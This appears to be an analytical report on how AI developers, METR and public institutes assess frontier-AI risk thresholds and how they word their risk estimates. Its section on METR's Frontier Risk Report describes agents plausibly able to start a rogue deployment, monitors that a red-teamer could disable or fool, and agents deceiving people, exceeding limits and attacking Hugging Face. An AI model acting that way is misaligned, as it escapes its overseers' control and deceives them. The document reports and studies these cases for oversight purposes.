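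| Best evidence for a crossing | Uplift of 2.5 times in a written trial |
| Best evidence against | Critical errors in every plan |
| Tests left out, and why | Virology questions, saturated since last year |
| Evidence that the model was trying | Review of its reasoning, which might miss concealment |
| Reliance on continuity | 56% without it; twice the training compute of the last model |
| Next test, and time needed to install more safeguards | April 3, or earlier if training changes; filters ready now |
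| Action, and its cost to legitimate users | Filters on; about 1 in 500 harmless biology requests blocked |
| Objections, in the objector's own words | "The trial was too small to support a figure as low as 6%." |
| Who decided, who reviewed, and who employs them | Chief executive; internal review team; one outside laboratory |
| Result that would change the verdict | No measurable uplift in a laboratory trial with 150 novices |

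## Judging whether AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on how fast a company's models are improving overall, so testing one model can't settle whether it has been met, as Astra's working attacks settled its cyber rating. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if progress is twice as fast as before and AI plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. In August 2026 the company wrote that the speed-up was still less than twofold, and on November 10 it declared the threshold met. METR was examining the company's internal data for most of the time in between.

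### The August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assessed the models the company had on July 15. By then, according to The Next Web, Claude wrote a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and the company's clearest tests had saturated. Anthropic also had an internal model called "Model 2", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than the Mythos models.

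In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before. It was fairly sure that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had since become a key factor in maintaining the faster pace.

The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor of just under 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator (a measure that changes before finished models' scores do) implied a factor of 1.97.

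METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

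METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed more about what to tell the public than about the facts. "Less than 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, so people who read only the public version would have thought the company was much further from its threshold than its own staff did. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. On a verdict form, the accurate entry for July would have been "not ruled out".

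The August report was still an improvement on February's. METR had criticized the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and had asked for more leading indicators. Anthropic's new analysis considered that possibility and included more indicators. Without these additions, METR would have had no private estimate to compare with the public one.

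### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's own assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data.

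METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, as well as unpublished dates on which models became available to most employees. It worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

METR's access was limited because Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed all of this, and the dropped check has little bearing on how fast the models improved.

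### From index scores to "around twice"

The table separates what METR measured from what it had to judge.

| Evidence or conclusion | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Measurement |
| Same comparison with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measurement, but choosing among the results is judgment |
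| Same comparison with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Measurement |
| Staff polls about their own work | About 12 times as fast | Self-report |
| Unpublished internal data | Redacted | Measurement and judgment |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | Around 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising | Judgment |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | Judgment |

The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index. The internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary. METR's figure is the slope of the scores since October 2025 divided by the slope before it. For example, if scores rose 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year since, the figure would be 1.9.

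Taken at face value, METR's interval leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, assuming the part of the interval above 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. So the index alone can't show whether the company has reached a doubling. The interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale.

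Those assumptions matter because nobody knows how far apart in difficulty the tests are. If the hardest tests, which only the newest models can pass, are 40% closer together than the index assumes, the recent gain of 19 points is only about 11, and the ratio falls to 1.1. If they are 50% further apart, the gain is 28.5 points and the ratio rises to about 2.9. These numbers are invented, but METR got the same range by varying its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so METR had little reason to prefer one based on the data.

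Adding the unreleased models helped with a different question, whether the change was lasting. Mowshowitz notes that with only public models, a skeptic could describe the record as a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that description hard to defend. They also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9.

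The comparison with all developers suggests the opposite, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores less reliable. METR also lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 as a reason the true acceleration could be smaller.

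A slow baseline period would affect the judgment about the threshold as well as the estimate. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy requires a doubling of the *fastest* rate the company sustained before AI helped much. If that rate was 12 points a year instead of 10, the current 19 points would be only 1.6 times as fast. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed the threshold. That is reasonable if the baseline period was typical, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it was.

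METR gave the staff polls very little weight. Employees voted with emoji reactions in Slack on how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their own work, and the October average was about 12 times. Kwa (2026) had calculated from the amount of code staff produced in the spring that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as fast. That result is compatible with a 12-fold speedup but isn't evidence for one that large. Even a speedup that large in researchers' own work wouldn't speed up research by as much, because they still have to wait for training runs.

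The interviews were more useful for understanding how AI might speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before. Their range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the statistical interval, as it should be given how much the analysis choices affect the result. It starts a little above the lowest alternative estimate, presumably because the unpublished evidence made an acceleration of only 10% look unlikely.

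The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks whose results can be graded. Anthropic's tests are also increasingly saturated, so the newest scores are the least certain, and they have the most influence on the later slope.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before, so it can't explain the acceleration. That leaves better methods, which could come from AI, from more or better researchers, or from a new technique that happened to make progress easier.

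METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic credited human researchers with the leap to Mythos Preview, which falls within the faster period. But Anthropic was referring only to "the gains we can identify", so there may have been others it couldn't trace.

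If the overall pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The table shows the same calculation with other values.

| Overall pace | AI caused 50% of the increase | AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

METR's central figures would therefore not meet a threshold that required AI alone to double progress. Anthropic's policy requires the overall pace to double, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it, so even 50% would meet that threshold.

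The attribution also affects what people infer about the future. Davidson argues that AI labor has already produced about a doubling without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments. He takes this to rule out the strictest theories of such bottlenecks, though not the possibility that one appears later. His argument assumes that AI labor caused the doubling, and someone who believes in a strict bottleneck can reply that the bottleneck would have prevented this, so a change in training methods must be the cause. Davidson accepts that some of the recent progress was simply easier to make, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. Only better evidence on the cause can settle the disagreement, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for favoring AI as the explanation.

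METR still mostly describes AI helping people. It found that models could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life" there.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered and list the kinds of evidence involved, which include intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

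Readers can therefore check the arithmetic on the published index scores, but not the reasons for the 80% or for preferring 2 to 1.4. Even the full evidence would leave some doubt. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information was confidential and could help competitors develop AI faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

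The reason is serious because describing which training method produced the most progress would help competitors, and a faster AI race is one of the dangers the threshold is meant to catch. The reason is weaker for results that a company can state without revealing how it got them. For example, if a company said "our algorithms improved 2.2 times as fast as in 2024" (an invented figure), competitors would learn very little about how to do the same. The number could still encourage them to spend more, but so could METR's published estimate of a doubling.

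Having METR as the only outside reader is also a problem. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It did criticize them, which is reassuring, but outsiders can't see criticism that an evaluator withholds. A second group could read the same unredacted evidence and write its own estimate before seeing METR's. If that group also arrived at about 2 and 80%, the public would have a better reason to trust the numbers without seeing the data. Mowshowitz supports a stronger remedy, a congressional subpoena for the full report.

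### Declaring the threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic gave its verdict in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and Zinner traces how the wording changed over two weeks. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it wrote that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

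Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A prospectus is an unusual place to report a safety judgment, but companies can face lawsuits for leaving important risks out of one. That gives Anthropic a reason to be candid there that it doesn't have on a voluntary policy page.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card concerns only that model, while the filing concerns the company's rate of progress, including models it had yet to finish, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

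A rule that counts expected progress can let a company act earlier. Suppose its models are improving at 1.7 times the old pace, and it expects 2.2 times for the next three models, due over nine months. If only observed progress counts, the company has to build and test those models before it can declare a doubling. By then it has already done the accelerated research that the safeguards were supposed to cover. Counting expected progress lets it act at the start. Anthropic's own record supports the earlier date, since METR dates the faster pace from October 2025 and its assessment came out 13 months later.

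Acting on a forecast also means sometimes acting unnecessarily. That seems the better mistake to risk here, because the forecasters who have been surprised by AI's effect on research this year mostly underestimated it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which makes continued acceleration plausible. But the material Anthropic redacted includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

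Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the verdict was right, because Anthropic didn't state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. "Expect" could also mean a 51% chance or a 90% one. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences could use this vagueness to conclude that it expects slightly less than a doubling. Anthropic could be more specific without helping its competitors by giving METR a sealed forecast now, with index scores, dates and probabilities. METR could grade and publish the forecast once the models are out.

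For now, the verdict has only a modest practical effect. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy describes plans for this stage, including a state called "eyes on everything", in which Anthropic would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, both people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy's more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

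### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives the company's main indicators. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

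The 88% figure is weak evidence about speed. A programmer who goes from making two changes a day by hand to making ten by guiding an AI system is five times as productive, but has still contributed to all ten. Similarly, people at Anthropic were directing most of the research while progress apparently doubled.

The index is better evidence because it measures the same kind of thing as METR's main comparison. But a single model above the trend could be a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic was in the same position in April, after Mythos Preview, and a lasting change looked likely only after several more models, some of them unreleased. Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon is the one that METR ruled out at Anthropic. If Google DeepMind is right about Argon, the two companies actually differ.

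Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true. Suppose the lab's models have always gained 10 points a year, but would now gain only 6 without AI because the easy improvements have run out. AI would then be a major factor, supplying 40% of the progress, even though the pace hadn't changed. Anthropic rewrote its threshold in July to exclude this case. Google DeepMind's assessment may also have changed between October and late November.

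The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets different thresholds. A model is High in AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. The same facts could therefore lead to different verdicts under the two companies' policies. A company in the condition METR describes at Anthropic would meet Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace but would be far from OpenAI's fivefold one, and its models might have reached OpenAI's High threshold long before overall progress doubled.

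Anthropic and Google DeepMind may really be progressing at different rates. METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers is what we would expect if Anthropic had sped up more than its competitors, though it also fits METR's other explanations. But differences in measurement are large enough to explain much of the contrast. METR's estimate for Anthropic alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions behind the scale, and Google DeepMind could fairly call 1.1 no significant speed-up. To separate real differences in progress from differences in measurement, one evaluator would have to score all three companies' models, including unreleased ones, on the same tests, date each model by when staff could first use it, and use the same baseline period for all of them.

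## How public institutes and international panels report risk

When a developer judges that its model may have crossed a threshold, its own policy determines what happens next. Public institutes and international panels use much of the same evidence, but they write for officials and have no product to release or hold back. Those officials often read only a summary and must judge from its wording how likely and how urgent a danger is.

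The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests and publishes the trends, as in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates individual models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews published research. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, summarized in its *Progress Report* (2026), combines confidential evidence from several companies into one industry-wide view.

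| | Evidence | Who judges | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK trend reports | Own tests of more than 30 systems | Institute staff | "roughly every eight months" |
| US model evaluations | Own tests of a named model | Center staff | "by about 8 months" |
| International AI Safety Report | Research published before December 2025 | More than 30 writers, after outside review | "If this trend continues" |
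| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | METR staff | "plausibly" |

### The UK's doubling time for cyber tasks

A main finding of the UK's December report was that the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In the body of the report, AISI called this doubling time an "estimated upper bound", meaning it estimated progress to be at least that fast. The executive summary omits this qualification, so anyone who read only the summary would have mistaken the slowest likely pace for the best estimate.

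The omission soon mattered, because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for the doubling time. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

For the newer figure, AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It gave each model up to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. It then fitted an exponential curve to the leading models since late 2024. The result stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. The token limit keeps models comparable but understates what they can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated company networks and expects that models would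 do even better with more.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the curve. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. It was right to leave this open, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI's work gives officials a good measure of the recent pace, but AISI wrote that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

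### Months behind the frontier

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, on a suite of benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. To express a gap in months, an evaluator combines the results into one score and finds when the leading models reached that score. The gap in months depends on how fast the leaders were improving. A model that is 10 points behind is eight months behind if the leaders gain 15 points a year, but four months if they gain 30.

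An overall figure can also hide how large the gap is in the field an official cares about. dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* lists mathematics, software engineering and natural science among the model's strongest areas, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. The UK institute, AISI, has estimated the gap for hacking skills alone. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks, so it put the gap at four to seven months. Readers can check this estimate from the dates, and the range shows that the gap depends on the kind of task.

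CAISI's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models had a heading stating that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable US models. The heading went further than the data, which showed that *one* US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. CAISI also describes itself as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI, which is a reason to read its comparisons of US and Chinese models closely.

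UK AISI and CAISI can assess a model quickly. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Before the weights were due, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated the model significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, so a preliminary assessment before they were published was more useful than a thorough one later.

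Other government assessments are harder to follow. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess the model. The White House later announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell which results would lead the government to ask for a delay.

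### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues based their forecast for software work on METR's early finding that the 80% time horizon doubled about every seven months. In the main text, they wrote that if this trend continues, AI "could" complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. In the key points at the start of the chapter, they wrote "will" instead, with the same condition.

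That condition was already doubtful when the report came out in February 2026. In January, after the report's December cut-off, METR had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so a model had reached "several hours" about three months after publication. The forecast wasn't false, because it was conditional, but an official who relied on it would have prepared too late.

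A second date, based on a faster growth rate, would have helped. Growing from 30 minutes to 24 hours, or three working days, takes 5.6 doublings. Counting from late 2025, 24 hours would be reached in early 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, and in late 2027 if each takes 131 days.

The report is more useful on where experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find it plausible that loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, could lead to outcomes as extreme as human extinction, and others don't. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. But they don't estimate how many experts hold each view, so readers can't tell whether "some" means a twentieth of the field or half of it.

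Their account of AI research is clearer because it includes probabilities. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that the next few years would include a two-year period with as much progress as 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%.

### METR's view of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

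The evidence on ability came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (including one to hack METR's own infrastructure), and the companies' accounts of how they used the agents. Agents could finish software projects that take people days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. The evidence on motive came mainly from incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their limits, usually to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. This behavior is closer to a habit of cutting corners than to a plan. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

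METR also examined whether the companies would notice a rogue deployment. One of its researchers, working inside Anthropic and playing a misbehaving AI, could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

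This upper limit makes the conclusion much more useful, because it separates what officials should worry about now from what is not yet possible. The lower part is vaguer because METR's summary gives no probability, so one reader could take "plausibly" to mean 5% and another 60%. The summary also describes the companies jointly, although their monitoring varied in quality, so a regulator can't tell which company to inspect first.

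METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Hiscott and colleagues report that in July, OpenAI's internal agents communicated and cooperated with one another, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack supports METR's warning about what internal agents can do, but not its prediction that they will be hard to shut down. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes regular assessments of this kind and lists a second one, from August to October.

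### What readers take "likely" to mean

British intelligence analysts long ago faced the same trouble with words like "plausibly". They now use a fixed scale, the Probability Yardstick:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
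| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts rate their confidence in the evidence as low, moderate or high, separately from probability, so "low confidence" doesn't mean "low probability". The probability yardstick has no entry for "low risk", a phrase that combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

People who agree to describe a risk with the same word may have different probabilities in mind. In 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

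Publishing a scale that defines probability terms only partly prevents readers from misinterpreting them. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported an experiment in 24 countries in which people read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the terms conveyed. Their estimates were consistently closer to 50% than the panel intended, and they understood the terms better when the numbers appeared beside them.

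Words for small probabilities can be even more misleading. European drug leaflets use "rare" for side effects that occur in fewer than one in 1,000 patients. In a 2004 study by Peter Knapp and colleagues, patients who read that pancreatitis was a rare side effect estimated its probability at 18% on average. Patients who were given the figure instead of the word estimated 2.1%, which was still too high.

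Where the number appears also matters. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested several formats on 924 people, using the US intelligence scale. Readers' interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time when they saw only words, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets right after the word. A link to the full scale or a pop-up made little difference compared with words alone.

Institutes should therefore put the number in the sentence, as in "highly unlikely (10–20%)". For catastrophes, they need more precise numbers than the yardstick gives. "Remote chance" covers everything up to 5%, but a developer using the 2.5% cutoff from the earlier example would add filters at 4% and not at 1%. Writing "a remote chance (about 1%, possibly as high as 4%)" would show that the risk could be on either side of the cutoff.

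Readers can also misinterpret numbers reported without a baseline. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the *odds* of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% succeeded with AI, not 47%.

Some statements about risk give no probability and would be true whether the chance of harm were one in a million or one in two. For example, when the UN published the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

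### What the EU asks developers to forecast

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns some of this reporting into a duty for developers. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it asks a signatory to do the following:

- Define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. These work much like capability thresholds.
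- Estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other developers.
- Estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, in numbers or in words.
- Allow a safety margin for later gains in ability, weak elicitation, and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

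The Code's requirement to estimate dates is valuable because people can later check the estimates against what happened. Its requirement to estimate risk is much looser, since it accepts entries such as "moderate" or "unlikely". Given the experiments on such words, the Commission's AI Office would learn more if it also asked for a percentage with each entry.

The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

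The public can see little of signatories' compliance. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but the Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders usually can't check whether a company has given a date for reaching its next risk tier, or whether the AI Office found the estimate too vague.

### Consensus reports and individual forecasts

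International panels report slowly, as their leaders admit. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explain that they added shorter updates because an annual report couldn't keep up. The first two came out on October 15 and November 25, 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The UN panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027. The panel can comment in between, but its warning about the July attack on Hugging Face came in late September, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). By contrast, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in the same month that METR published its findings on Anthropic.

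Individual forecasters are fast, but their forecasts are unstable. Cotra, for example, raised her time-horizon forecast too far after one strong model. Individual forecasters also usually answer one question, while the international report covers many topics, including cyberattacks, jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots. An official who doesn't yet know which danger to prepare for needs that breadth.

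A panel's main weakness is that its members have to agree on the text. The agreed wording may be weaker than what most of them believe, and readers can't tell by how much. A single author doesn't have to compromise, but a single forecast shows readers no disagreement. Panels could easily show the range of views by asking every contributor for private probabilities on about ten questions and publishing the spread.

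Agreement between the official bodies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share people and methods. Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel. The UK institute provides the international report's secretariat and uses METR's method for measuring task length. METR is a partner of the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. An error in METR's method could therefore appear in several reports that seem to confirm one another.

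Suppose an official has until March 1 to decide whether to fund a program that would protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks and take 18 months to build. The official can use the consensus report to establish that the danger is serious, and the latest institute tests to see what models can do now. Several independent forecasters should then estimate the probability that models will become capable of assisting such attacks within those 18 months. If the program costs $20 million and would avert an expected $400 million of damage if models gain that ability in time, it is worth funding when the probability is above 5%. Forecasts of 10%, 30% and 60% all support the program, even though they differ widely. If the forecasts are instead 1%, 4% and 15%, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the official should spend the time left before March finding out why the forecasters differ.
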